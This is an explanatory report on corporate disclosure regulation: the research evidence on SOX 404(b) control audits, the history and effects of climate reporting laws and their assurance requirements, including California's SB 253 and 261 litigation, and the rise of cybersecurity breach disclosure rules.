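A better way to isolate the auditor's effect is to compare similar companies on either side of a legal threshold. The main threshold in the United States is a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of $75 million. Companies above it had to comply with Section 404 from 2004, while the SEC kept postponing the deadline for those below it.

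*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Peter Iliev, 2010) compared small companies on either side of the $75 million float threshold. Those that had to comply paid significantly higher audit fees and had lower stock returns, according to the SEC's review of the research. Iliev also found that they reported earnings more cautiously, which suggests that managers had less room to make the accounts look better than they were. But companies below the threshold filed no control report in those years, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the auditor's opinion from that of management's assessment. It also covers the expensive first years under AS 2. And some companies deliberately kept their float under $75 million, which made the two groups somewhat less alike than the design requires.

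The bank rules of 1991 provide an earlier test. Anne Beatty and Jennifer Altamuro, in *How Does Internal Control Regulation Affect Financial Reporting?* (2010), compared banks above the $500 million asset threshold with smaller, exempt banks, before and after the rules took effect. At the banks that had to comply, the sums set aside for bad loans predicted actual losses better, and earnings predicted future earnings and cash flows better. Fewer of these banks reported profits that just cleared a target. These results are encouraging, given Niemeier's low opinion of those audits. As in Iliev's study, though, the requirements for management's report and the auditor's report took effect together, so the study cannot isolate the effect of auditing. It also did not test whether the control reports themselves were accurate.

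*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), by Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay, came closest to isolating the auditor's effect. It covers 2007 to 2014, when both larger and smaller companies had to publish management's assessment of their controls but only the larger ones needed an auditor's opinion. The paper estimates how many exempt companies had ineffective controls but reported otherwise. The exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees over the period. But the companies that hid weaknesses earned an estimated $719 million less in later years because they had not fixed them, and their share prices stayed too high for a while, delaying a $935 million fall in market value. That fall is not a loss to the economy in the way the lost earnings are, since the shares would have fallen anyway, but investors who bought in the meantime overpaid. Both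 estimates depend on the researchers having identified the right companies.

The opposite happened when the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue from mandatory audits of their controls in 2020. Many of these companies had bought the audits for years. A 2024 working paper by McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited, as summarized by the SEC, found that far fewer bought them after the exemption. Yet the exempt companies reported weaknesses in their controls about as often as companies that still had to be audited, and the paper found no detectable fall in the quality of their accounts.

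The two findings may both be right. The companies exempted in 2020 had recently had their controls audited, and controls deteriorate slowly. Many were also firms with little or no revenue, such as drug developers, whose simple accounts leave less to get wrong. The exemption removed the requirement that auditors look for material weaknesses in controls, but they still check the accounts every year and must tell management and the audit committee in writing about any material weakness they find while doing so.

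Restatement rates don't settle the question either. From 2021 to 2023, excluding newly listed companies with special exemptions, 5.4% of the smallest class of filers restated a given year's accounts for a material error, compared with 4.8% of mid-sized filers, whose controls auditors test. Those rates are surprisingly close, given that the two groups' rates of adverse reports on controls were 42% and 16%. But the smallest filers, which are exempt from that testing, tend to have low revenue, and low-revenue companies restate less often. Errors must also be found before they can be restated, and more may go unnoticed at companies whose controls aren't audited.

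### How often the warning came in time

The most serious evidence against the audit comes from Sarah Rice and David Weber's *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), which studied audited companies that restated their accounts because of an underlying control weakness. Only a minority had reported the weakness while the accounts were wrong. The rest had told investors that their controls worked. The share that gave warning also declined over time, which casts doubt on whether better controls fully explain the fall in adverse audited reports in the table above, from 15.8% to 3.5% in six years. Companies were fixing a backlog of weaknesses in those years, but auditors may also have been finding or reporting fewer of those that remained.

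A smaller study by Radu and Zanella (2023), which GAO describes, measured both how often auditors missed control problems and how often they raised false alarms. It compared 53 audited companies that had restated their accounts between 2005 and 2018 with 53 that had not. Auditors had issued an adverse opinion on controls at 18 of the restating companies, during the misstatement or in the year before. At the other 35, the auditor had approved the controls and revised that opinion only after the problem became public. Only about three of the companies that had not restated had received an adverse opinion.

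We can use these rates to estimate how useful an audited report is to an investor. In a group of 1,000 audited companies, 50 would have to restate their financial statements, at roughly the rate for mid-sized filers.

- Of the 50 that will restate, 17 get an adverse report and 33 get a clean one.
- Of the 950 that won't, about 54 get an adverse report and 896 get a clean one.
- After an adverse report, the chance of a restatement is 17 in 71, or 24%.
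- After a clean report, it is 33 in 929, or 3.6%.

An adverse report raises the risk almost fivefold, from 5% to 24%, while a clean one lowers it only to 3.6%. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 53 companies. But even if they were off by a fair amount, an adverse report would still change the risk much more than a clean one, because most companies are sound to begin with.

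The same pattern holds for fraud. Donelson, Ege and McInnis examined some 14,000 auditors' opinions on the controls of large and mid-sized companies and checked which companies were found within three years to have committed accounting fraud, counting frauds that led to a settled shareholder class action or a federal enforcement case. Auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of the 127 frauds, or 28%. According to the American Accounting Association's press release on the study, *Much criticized though it has been* (2017), fraud came to light 80% to 90% more often at companies with a reported weakness than at companies in general.

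The link that the researchers called an early warning system is a loose one. Auditors issued about 1,500 adverse opinions, and Ege conceded that these foretold fraud "only infrequently". In three-quarters of the 36 cases, the fraud was already under way when the auditor reported the weakness. The auditors had noticed conditions that made fraud easy but had not detected the fraud itself. Weaknesses confined to one account did not predict fraud, so the link came entirely from company-wide failings such as general accounting incompetence.

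The study suggests why management's own report is a poor safeguard in the 91 frauds without a warning. Of 127 fraud cases, 111 named the chief executive and 108 named the chief financial officer. These two officers certify the company's controls, so their own attestation is worth least when they are cheating. Having an auditor assess the controls doesn't fully solve this, because a chief executive can often override a sound procedure, but the auditor is at least separate from the officers who certify them.

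Rice and Weber's result and the fraud study agree quite closely, though people sometimes cite them on opposite sides of the argument over Section 404(b). Auditors gave advance warning in perhaps a third of the cases where something was badly wrong, and critics stress the other two-thirds. Neither study can count the frauds and errors that companies prevented by repairing their controls, and this prevention may be most of the benefit.

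### What the audit costs

Audit firms charge one fee for examining the accounts and the controls together, so the cost of Section 404(b) can only be estimated indirectly. GAO looked at 98 companies that became subject to the requirement between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies started early, and they rose by $47,000 the year after. After adjusting for revenue, GAO found that non-exempt companies had fees about 19% higher than exempt ones. The sample was random but too small to represent all US companies.

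Other estimates are of the same order, as the SEC's review shows.

| Estimate | Amount per company |
|---|---|
| SEC, 2019, total cost | $210,000 a year |
| Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon, 2017, audit fees only | About $100,000 a year |
| Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017, audit fees only, companies worth under $300 million | $73,165 a year |
| SEC staff survey, including consultants and the company's own labor | $759,000 in the first year |

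Compliance costs fall with experience and are less of a burden for larger companies. Ivy Zhang (2007) compared companies that received longer and shorter postponements of Section 404 because their fiscal years ended on different dates. Among the smallest, with a median market value of $22 million, a longer postponement raised company value by 1.3%, or close to $290,000 at the median. Among companies with a median value of $509 million, the difference was not significant. Some costs do not appear in audit fees. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Allen (2025) presented research suggesting that Section 404(b) may reduce innovation at young companies, whatever their size.

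The clearest financial benefit is cheaper capital. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2009) followed companies that had disclosed a control problem and later received a clean audit opinion. Around the time of that opinion, the return that investors demanded fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points, according to the SEC. On $50 million of equity, that would be worth about $750,000 a year, well above GAO's estimate of the added audit fee. This saving applies only to companies that fixed a weakness, and a company that never had one gains much less from an audit confirming that.

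Official support for auditing financial controls at mid-sized companies has weakened since 2011. That year, SEC staff studied companies with a float of $75 million to $250 million and found that auditors' testing had generally revealed deficiencies that management had not disclosed. According to Claims Journal (2011), the staff found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of investor protection. By 2026 the SEC was proposing to exempt many more companies, arguing that newer standards for ordinary audits may have reduced both the costs and the benefits of a separate opinion on controls.

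Most companies that are exempt from the audit don't buy one. Fewer than 6% bought one voluntarily in 2024, compared with up to 7% between 2005 and 2011. The SEC takes this as a sign that most exempt companies think the cost exceeds the benefit, but it concedes that managers may ignore benefits to people outside the company. Managers may also decline because they don't want their controls tested, and the figures don't show how many decline for that reason rather than to save money.

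The dispute is hardest to resolve for the largest companies. The audit has been mandatory since 2004 for established companies with a float above $700 million, so researchers have no exempt group to compare them with, and the threshold studies all cover small and mid-sized firms. The largest companies also have more analysts and institutional investors watching them, which may make the audit less necessary, but their low rate of weaknesses may equally be a result of two decades of audits.

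## How did climate reporting become law, and did the reports improve?

In 2013, the UK began requiring listed companies to include their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Large companies had by then been publishing these figures for about a decade. The EU, California, Australia and others have since passed broader laws, and most of the newer ones also require some assurance. As with financial controls, private organizations had already written the criteria, and many companies had years of practice. But no corporate fraud prompted the change, and California later lost an argument in court because there had been none.

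### The voluntary tools

The criteria came from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which the World Resources Institute, a research nonprofit, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business association, started in 1998. Its corporate standard, published in 2001 and revised in 2004, sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers the company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from generating the energy it buys, and Scope 3 those of its suppliers and customers. An oil company's Scope 1 includes emissions from the gas it burns at its refineries, and its Scope 3 includes the exhaust of cars that run on its gasoline.

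The protocol did for emissions roughly what COSO's framework did for financial controls, but it left companies some choices. For example, a company that owns 40% of a refinery run by a partner counts 40% of the refinery's emissions if it draws its boundary by ownership, but none if it draws it by who operates the site. Two honest companies in the same position can therefore publish different figures, and an auditor would approve both.

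The pressure to report came from investors. In 2002 the Carbon Disclosure Project, a London nonprofit now called CDP, wrote to the world's 500 largest companies on behalf of 35 investors with $4.5 trillion in assets. It asked how much the companies emitted and what climate change meant for their business. CDP has sent questionnaires every year since, and more than 23,000 companies answered in 2023. Companies could refuse to answer or keep their answers private.

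Investors did value companies somewhat less when they didn't disclose. Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz (2014), in *Firm-Value Effects of Carbon Emissions and Carbon Disclosures*, studied S&P 500 companies from 2006 to 2008. Company value was $212,000 lower for each additional thousand tonnes of emissions, and the median company that disclosed was worth about $2.3 billion more than comparable companies that didn't. Grossman's unravelling argument predicts such a gap, but it also predicts that the silent companies would then disclose. Many didn't, perhaps because they had never measured their emissions and investors couldn't tell them from companies with something to hide.

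CDP's early questions centered on emissions. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), a group of executives from finance and industry, focused more on how climate change would affect a company's finances. In 2017 it recommended 11 disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. One was how well the company's strategy would hold up under different scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less. A bank might, for example, estimate its mortgage losses if homes on a stretch of coast became uninsurable. Among the thousand or so largest US listed companies, the share reporting along TCFD lines rose from 4% in 2019 to 60% in 2023, according to G&Institute's *G&A/ Ceres Research*.

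### Why governments stepped in

The task force grew out of financial regulators' worry that climate change could damage the financial system as a whole. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, described the danger to insurers in September 2015. He said storms and floods could destroy insured property, and people harmed by climate change could sue the companies they blamed. A sudden change in policy or technology could also wipe out much of the value of companies that depended on fossil fuels, and investors who lacked information about these risks might reprice those companies all at once. Carney also chaired the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial regulators of the G20 countries. The board set up the task force that December, during the Paris climate conference.

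The Paris Agreement gave governments a second motive to require climate reporting. They had promised to hold warming well below 2°C, which would take a great deal of private investment. Under the European Commission's 2018 plan for sustainable finance, company reports would give banks and funds the data they needed to move money toward cleaner businesses. The EU's 2022 reporting directive followed from that plan.

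The SEC told US companies in 2010 that its existing rules could require them to discuss climate risks, but it did not propose a dedicated rule until March 2022. Benjamin (2026), in *The SEC and Climate Litigation*, attributes the delay to climate politics, companies' resistance, and judges' growing hostility to the agency. The proposal drew more than 24,000 comments. In a sample of 102, many investors and some companies broadly supported it, though a number of commenters objected to requiring Scope 3 disclosure. Amalgamated Bank wanted more Scope 3 disclosure because it needed other companies' emissions data to analyze its own loans and investments. Allstate, an insurer, wanted Scope 3 disclosure to be voluntary and the assurance requirement to be more flexible, and the SEC moved toward Allstate's position on both points. Benjamin adds that the companies most exposed to climate change have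 the strongest incentive to obscure that exposure.

The closest climate equivalent to Enron was the case against ExxonMobil. In 2018 New York's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had misled investors about how it accounted for the future cost of climate regulation. A judge ruled for ExxonMobil after a trial in 2019.

### What the laws require

The table gives each law as lawmakers or regulators adopted it. Several have since changed.

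| Law | Companies covered | What they must publish | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK regulations, 2013 | About 1,100 listed companies | Scope 1 and 2 emissions, with a ratio such as tonnes per £1 million of sales | None |
| EU Non-Financial Reporting Directive, 2014 | About 11,700 large listed companies, banks and insurers | Policies, risks and results on the environment, staff, human rights and corruption | Auditor confirms that the statement exists; member states may require more |
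| EU Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, 2022 | About 50,000 companies, in stages | A detailed statement under common standards, including all three scopes where material | Limited on the whole statement, with a possible move to reasonable |
| California SB 253, 2023 | Companies doing business in the state with over $1 billion in revenue | Scope 1 and 2 from 2026, Scope 3 from 2027 | Limited on Scope 1 and 2 from 2026, reasonable from 2030 |
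| California SB 261, 2023 | Companies doing business in the state with over $500 million in revenue | Climate-related financial risks, every two years | None |
| SEC climate rule, 2024 | Companies registered with the SEC | Material climate risks; larger companies also report Scope 1 and 2 if material | Limited on emissions, then reasonable for the largest companies |
| Australian law, 2024 | Large companies, in stages from 2025 | Climate risks and all three scopes, based on international standards | Limited on part of the report at first, reasonable on all of it by the fourth year |

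The UK rule was the narrowest, requiring companies to publish one comparable set of emissions figures. The Climate Change Act of 2008 had required the government to either mandate company emissions reports or explain to Parliament why it had not, and the government mandated them. The EU's 2014 directive covered many more subjects but let companies choose their own framework and format. The European Commission later concluded that the reports were hard to compare and often left out information readers wanted. The 2022 directive required companies to follow detailed standards instead.

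The SEC's rule would have required companies to report climate matters that were important to their investors. The EU's 2022 directive also requires companies to report their significant effects on people and the environment, even where these cost shareholders nothing. Lawyers call this double materiality. The directive would cover the polluted river from the unravelling example.

The SEC adopted its final climate disclosure rule on March 6, 2024. The rule would have required companies to describe how material climate risks affected their strategy and outlook, how they managed those risks, and what targets they had set (Harvard EELP, *Eighth Circuit Says SEC Must Defend or Revise Climate Risk Disclosure Rule*, 2025). The largest companies would have needed limited assurance on their emissions for fiscal years beginning in 2029 and reasonable assurance from 2033. Companies would also have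 reported costs and losses from severe weather in a note to their accounts, which the ordinary financial audit would have covered. No company has had to comply, because the SEC suspended the rule within weeks and by August 2026 was moving to repeal it (Duman, *SEC Climate Disclosure Rule Heads for Rescission as California's Reporting Deadline Arrives*, 2026).

Elsewhere, governments mostly draw on the climate standard of the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which was set up in 2021 by the foundation that oversees the accounting rules most countries use. The standard, published in June 2023, keeps the TCFD's four headings and adds all three scopes of emissions. It is binding only where a government adopts it. By mid-2025, about three dozen jurisdictions, including Australia, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Turkey, had adopted it or were moving to do so. The ISSB leaves assurance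 requirements to each jurisdiction.

### How the laws add assurance

Most of these laws begin with limited assurance, and several then move to reasonable assurance. The interval gives companies time to build controls over data that facilities managers may have kept in spreadsheets. Section 404 allowed no such interval, which made its first year more expensive.

Lawmakers have also generally wanted emissions figures checked before narratives. California's SB 253 requires assurance of emissions, while its companion on climate risk, SB 261, requires none. New Zealand, which in 2021 became the first country to pass a law based on the TCFD, requires assurance only of emissions. The EU and Australia also require assurance of the narrative. Part of the narrative consists of forecasts, and an auditor can test the reasoning behind a forecast but not whether it will come true.

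Reasonable assurance of direct emissions figures is well established. Since 2005 the EU's emissions trading system has required power stations and factories to surrender a permit for every tonne they emit, and an independent verifier has to approve each site's annual total. California's carbon market has a similar arrangement. Governments insisted on thorough checking from early on because misreporting emissions in these systems changes how much a company has to pay.

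Until recently, auditors of broader sustainability reports worked under a general standard for non-financial engagements and a supplement on greenhouse gases. In November 2024 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose auditing standards most countries outside the United States use, published a replacement, the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000 (ISSA 5000). It covers any sustainability topic and reporting framework, and both limited and reasonable assurance. Engineers and other non-accountants may use it. It applies to reporting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. For limited assurance, the auditor must identify the disclosures likely to contain a material error and do enough work to check them. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must consider how each disclosure could be wrong, such as a missing site or a figure from the wrong year,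 and examine the company's controls over the data.

Consider an invented bakery company with 30 bakeries and a fleet of delivery trucks. It reports Scope 1 emissions of 15,216 tonnes. Each line is a quantity multiplied by an emission factor, which converts fuel or gas into its warming effect. (The small amounts of methane and nitrous oxide from burning fuel are left out here.)

| Source | Quantity | Factor | Tonnes |
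|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas for ovens | 200,000 million Btu | 53.06 kg per million Btu | 10,612 |
| Diesel for trucks | 400,000 gallons | 10.21 kg per gallon | 4,084 |
| Leaked refrigerant | 400 kg | 1,300 kg per kg | 520 |
| Total | | | 15,216 |

The auditor decides that an error of 5% of the total, or 761 tonnes, would matter to readers. The auditor first checks for missing sources by comparing the list of bakeries with the property register and the utility accounts, and finds a bakery that the company bought during the year and forgot to include. That bakery burned 12,000 million Btu of gas, which adds 637 tonnes.

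The auditor next draws 60 of the 30 listed bakeries' 360 monthly gas bills at random and compares them with the company's spreadsheet. The 60 bills total about 33,000 million Btu, and the spreadsheet understates them by 330, or 1%, because a clerk misread some of them. If the same rate holds for all the bills, the company has left out 2,000 million Btu, or 106 tonnes of emissions. The auditor also checks diesel purchases against the fuel-card statements, and the emission factors against the government's published list, since using the gasoline factor for diesel would understate truck emissions by 14%.

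The errors total 743 tonnes, just under the limit. That margin is too small, because a different sample of 60 bills could easily have produced a larger estimate. The company adds the missing bakery, which leaves an estimated error of 106 tonnes, about 0.7% of the corrected total, and the auditor can give a positive opinion.

With limited assurance, the auditor would mainly ask staff how they had compiled the figure and compare gas use per loaf with the previous year's. The auditor might notice the missing bakery if its bread was in the production total, but would almost certainly not notice the misread bills.

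None of these steps works well for Scope 3. The bakery could estimate the emissions from growing its wheat by multiplying what it spent on flour by an industry average. An auditor could check the spending and the arithmetic, but the average would be the same whether the farmers used a lot of fertilizer or hardly any.

### What companies chose to report

Before governments required emissions reports, companies could largely choose what to count. In *Strategic Environmental Disclosure*, Kim and Lyon (2011) studied electric utilities that took part in a US government registry of voluntary emissions cuts. A utility could register individual projects without reporting its total emissions. As a group, the participants reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and emissions fell at utilities that stayed out of the registry. The researchers could detect this because utilities' fuel use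 and output were already on record elsewhere.

*Voluntary Disclosure of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Depoers, Jeanjean and Jérôme, 2016) compared the emissions totals that large French companies gave CDP with those in the companies' own reports. The totals in the companies' own reports tended to be lower. Some of the difference may come from legitimate choices about which emissions to count, but those choices evidently tended to favor the company in reports meant for the general public.

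The TCFD's recommendations did not prevent selective reporting either. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and colleagues (2022) used a language model to sort climate passages by TCFD heading in the annual reports of more than 800 companies that had endorsed the recommendations. The companies wrote mainly about governance and risk management, which they could cover by describing a committee, and much less about strategy or about metrics and targets. In a later study, the same team examined 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 for climate commitments that lacked specifics. Companies that backed voluntary disclosure initiatives made more of these vague commitments, while companies that large investors had targeted for pressure made fewer. Companies that made more vague commitments also tended to have faster growth in emissions. These are correlations, and a language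 model can misread a sentence, but the pattern fits what the theory of cheap talk predicts when nobody checks.

Courts have blocked SB 261, California's climate-risk reporting law, since November 2025, but companies may still file reports with the state voluntarily. *Early Voluntary SB 261 Disclosures Practices* (Morrison, 2026) reports that about 88% of the early filers used the TCFD framework. G&A Institute and Ceres, a nonprofit that campaigns on sustainability, analyzed the 154 reports filed by early May 2026. Of these, 92% described the board's oversight of climate issues. Although these companies chose to report, only 12% put a figure on the financial impact and only 12% mentioned a formal transition plan. The law would cover about 2,675 companies, and the number of reports filed is less than 6% of that.

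### Did mandatory reporting cut emissions?

Studies of two mandates have found that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% once companies had to report them. In *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance*, Downar, Ernstberger, Reichelstein and colleagues (2021) compared UK companies subject to the 2013 rule with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in gross profit margins. The researchers used data from the registry of the EU's emissions trading system, where verifiers had checked every site, so changes in how UK companies counted emissions could not explain the result.

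The finding is a little surprising because the same registry had already made each site's emissions public. The UK rule added a company-wide total to the annual report, where shareholders and directors would see it. The UK also introduced a minimum carbon price for power generation in 2013, which could explain part of the fall but would not account for cuts by manufacturers.

Since 2010, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required industrial sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year to report their emissions. It published the first figures in January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that sites cut their emissions by 7.9% after disclosure. The evidence suggested that they did so because managers could, for the first time, compare their plants' emissions with those of competitors. Worry about future regulation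 seems to have added to the effect.

Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) found in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* that emissions per unit of electricity fell 7% at power plants under the same program. But companies that owned both reporting and exempt plants shifted emissions toward the exempt ones, so at least for those companies, some of the measured reduction never happened. Any law with a size threshold may have the same flaw.

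All three studies measure direct emissions. They are good evidence that Scope 1 reporting can lead to modest cuts, weaker evidence about Scope 2, and no evidence about Scope 3. They also provide little evidence about assurance, because the UK rule didn't require any and the EPA uses no outside auditor, relying instead on a signed certification from each site and the agency's own data checks. Publication was apparently enough to change behavior in both cases, though verifiers had already checked the underlying UK figures for another purpose.

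### Did the reports become more accurate?

Lower emissions don't show that companies report them well, and the best evidence on report quality comes from comparing countries. *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that companies' shares became easier to trade after their country made environmental and social reporting mandatory, a sign that investors were better informed. The effect was strongest when a government body imposed the requirement and companies could not opt out by explaining why. But the study covers environmental and social reporting in general, not climate reporting specifically, and easier trading is an indirect measure of whether a particular number is right.

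Assurance spread well before most laws required it. According to the International Federation of Accountants' *The State of Play* (2024), 51% of large companies in about 20 jurisdictions obtained assurance on at least some sustainability information for 2019, and 69% did for 2022. By contrast, hardly any large US company volunteered for an audit of its financial controls in the 1990s. Limited assurance on a few chosen figures is much cheaper than an audit of controls, and it carries less risk because a company that finds an error in its emissions total isn't admitting a breach of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act.

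Most studies have found that this assurance improves accuracy, with some reservations. Ballou, Chen, Grenier and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality*, found that companies with assured reports were more likely to correct figures from earlier years. In audited financial accounts, such a correction usually suggests that the audit missed something, but here it seems more often to mean that a newly hired auditor found old errors. Gipper, Sequeira and Shi (2023), in *Carbon Accounting Quality*, measured how closely companies' reported emissions follow their business activity, because a factory's emissions should rise and fall with its output. Assured figures followed activity more closely.

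Both results could partly reflect which companies buy assurance, since a company with a competent sustainability department is more likely both to hire an auditor and to get its figures right without one. Climate researchers have had no comparison as clean as the one Ge, Koester and McVay made for Section 404. The EU's 2014 directive may yet provide one, because France, Italy and Spain required outside verification of the reports and most member states didn't.

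The first reports under the EU's 2022 directive came out in early 2025, covering fiscal 2024. EFRAG, the body that drafts the EU's reporting standards, reviewed 656 of these reports in its *State of Play 2025*. About 10% of the companies treated all ten of the environmental, social and governance topics in the standards as material, so most left some topics out, as the standards allow. About 55% disclosed a climate transition plan, compared with the 12% in California's voluntary filings, though the two studies may have counted plans differently. Nearly all the reports carried limited assurance, and auditors rarely qualified their conclusions.

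With so many clean conclusions, readers can't easily use them to tell good reports from bad. Even in audits of financial controls, where auditors provide reasonable assurance, the higher level, a clean opinion is of little use in predicting a later restatement. The EU's auditors may have helped more before publication, by making companies document how they decided which topics were material and where each figure came from, but nobody has measured that effect. The EU has since removed most companies from the directive and dropped the planned move to reasonable assurance.

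### California's laws in late 2026

California was the first US state to require companies to report their emissions (SB 253) and their climate-related financial risks (SB 261). The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) cites the appeal opinion's estimate that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued in 2024, arguing among other things that the laws violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. A district judge refused to block either law. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended SB 261 while it considered the case, and on November 9, 2026 a divided three-judge panel ruled.

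The panel let the Scope 1 and 2 requirements stand. The majority reasoned that these emissions are facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment, and that publishing them works "like product warnings in capital markets". It therefore treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which the government may regulate more freely. The majority accepted that the state had a substantial interest in informing investors and reducing emissions, and it relied on studies showing that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

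California also argued that the laws would prevent companies from misleading the public about their climate record. The court rejected this argument because, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains, the state's evidence did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled anyone. Congress could point to Enron and WorldCom when it legislated, but a government that acts before a scandal has less proof of deception to offer a court.

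Scope 3 and SB 261 did worse. The majority held that Scope 3 concerns the conduct of other businesses, so the requirement had to meet the strictest constitutional test and probably failed it. A company would have to collect the data from its suppliers or estimate it from industry averages, and the court found neither method accurate enough to justify the burden. The state had also offered no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. SB 261 probably failed because it requires companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to judge how climate change should shape their strategy.

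The court's distinction is close to the one an auditor would make between fuel bills and forecasts. The majority's suggestion that the state could instead encourage voluntary disclosure, for both Scope 3 and SB 261, is harder to defend on the evidence. When disclosure was voluntary, companies mostly described their committees and left out the financial impact.

The ruling covers only whether California may enforce the laws while the case continues. The district court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can survive without its Scope 3 provision. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could fall as well. A separate suit by ExxonMobil is also pending, and both cases now depend on First Amendment questions.

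The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on November 10, the day after the ruling. SB 253 requires limited assurance from the start, but the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which enforces the law, decided not to enforce that requirement in the first year. CARB's *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026) allows companies to submit figures they had already prepared for another purpose, with or without assurance. A company that was not collecting emissions data when CARB announced this policy in December 2024, and had no plans to, can instead send a letter saying so. CARB will publish the reports and letters that companies upload, according to Ropes & Gray's *CARB Publishes Additional 2026 Reporting Guidance* (2026). The letters will at least help investors distinguish companies that had no data from those that might be hiding it, which they could not do when reporting was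 voluntary.

CARB is still writing the rules for 2027 and later. It has been considering limited assurance from 2027, and Mondaq's list of standards under review includes an international standard for verifying greenhouse gas statements, EU-aligned frameworks, the American accounting profession's standards and ISSA 5000. The choice will affect when companies can report as well as the cost. In a letter to CARB, Ceres estimated that assurance takes roughly 90 days after a company has calculated its emissions, so a company that finishes its calculations in May would have an assured figure in August.

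## Why are companies' cybersecurity reports to investors mandatory but not audited?

US companies have two duties to disclose a cyberattack. State laws, beginning with California's in 2002, make them notify the people whose data the attackers took. An SEC rule of July 2023 makes listed companies tell investors about any attack that matters to the business, and describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk. Neither duty requires an audit, and the SEC declined to make companies disclose whether anyone had audited their security.

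### Notice to victims

In April 2002, hackers broke into a California state data center that held payroll records for about 265,000 state employees, including legislators. The employees heard about it weeks later. That September, the state passed a law requiring businesses and state agencies, starting in July 2003, to notify Californians when an unauthorized person acquired their unencrypted personal data.

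In late 2004 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, found that it had supplied records to criminals posing as legitimate customers. In February 2005 it notified only about 35,000 people in California, the one state with a law requiring companies to notify people of such breaches. After protests elsewhere, it notified some 110,000 more. Other states then copied California's law, and by 2018 all 50 had one.

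Breach notification lets victims freeze their credit or watch their accounts. It should also push companies to protect data better. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) says this pressure comes mainly from companies' fear of harm to their reputation and sales.

The best-known test of these laws found a modest effect. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws in different years, the study compared states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, covering 2002 to 2007, found a reduction of 2%, according to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

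Breach notification laws could never have had a large effect on identity theft as a whole, because corporate breaches caused at most about 35% of the thefts whose cause was known. The data may also understate the benefit, because a person who receives a breach letter is probably more likely to notice a theft and report it. A law could therefore increase reports while reducing thefts. An average also mixes strong laws with weak ones. Some states make companies notify a regulator as well as the victims, and some let a company stay silent if it judges that the breach is unlikely to hurt anyone. A later article, described in Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, uses such differences to identify which laws work.

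### From guidance to a rule

Investors had no equivalent right to notice. In 2011, SEC staff advised companies that existing rules on matters such as risk factors and legal proceedings could require them to discuss cybersecurity, even though no disclosure rule mentioned it. In 2018, the Commission itself issued fuller guidance, which covered the board's role and warned insiders not to trade before a breach became public.

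Two breaches had shown why guidance might be needed. Yahoo learned in late 2014 that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of users, but told investors nothing until September 2016, when it was selling its main business to Verizon. Its successor company paid the SEC a $35 million penalty in 2018. Equifax, a credit bureau, discovered in July 2017 that hackers had taken data on what turned out to be about 147 million people, and announced the breach six weeks later. Before the announcement, an executive who had worked out what had happened sold his shares, and he later went to prison for it.

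Companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the guidance, but it is less clear whether they wrote anything more useful. The SEC's adopting release for the 2023 rule (SEC, 2023) cites a study of Fortune 100 companies' filings, in which the share naming cybersecurity as a focus of the board's risk oversight rose from 76% in 2018 to 95% in 2022, and the share describing efforts to reduce the risk rose from 85% to 99%. Among all companies filing US annual reports in 2022, about 73% made some cybersecurity disclosure. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) reports that researchers agree companies lengthened their cybersecurity disclosures after SEC guidance but disagree about whether quality improved. SEC staff found that companies still differed widely in how specifically they described an attack's cause, scope and effects.

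Companies were also slow to disclose breaches. In 2021 they took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and another 80 days to disclose it. The median delay after discovery was 56 days, so some very late disclosures raised the average. Companies use Form 8-K to report important events between regular reports, and only 35 of the 71,505 filed in 2022 reported a material cybersecurity incident.

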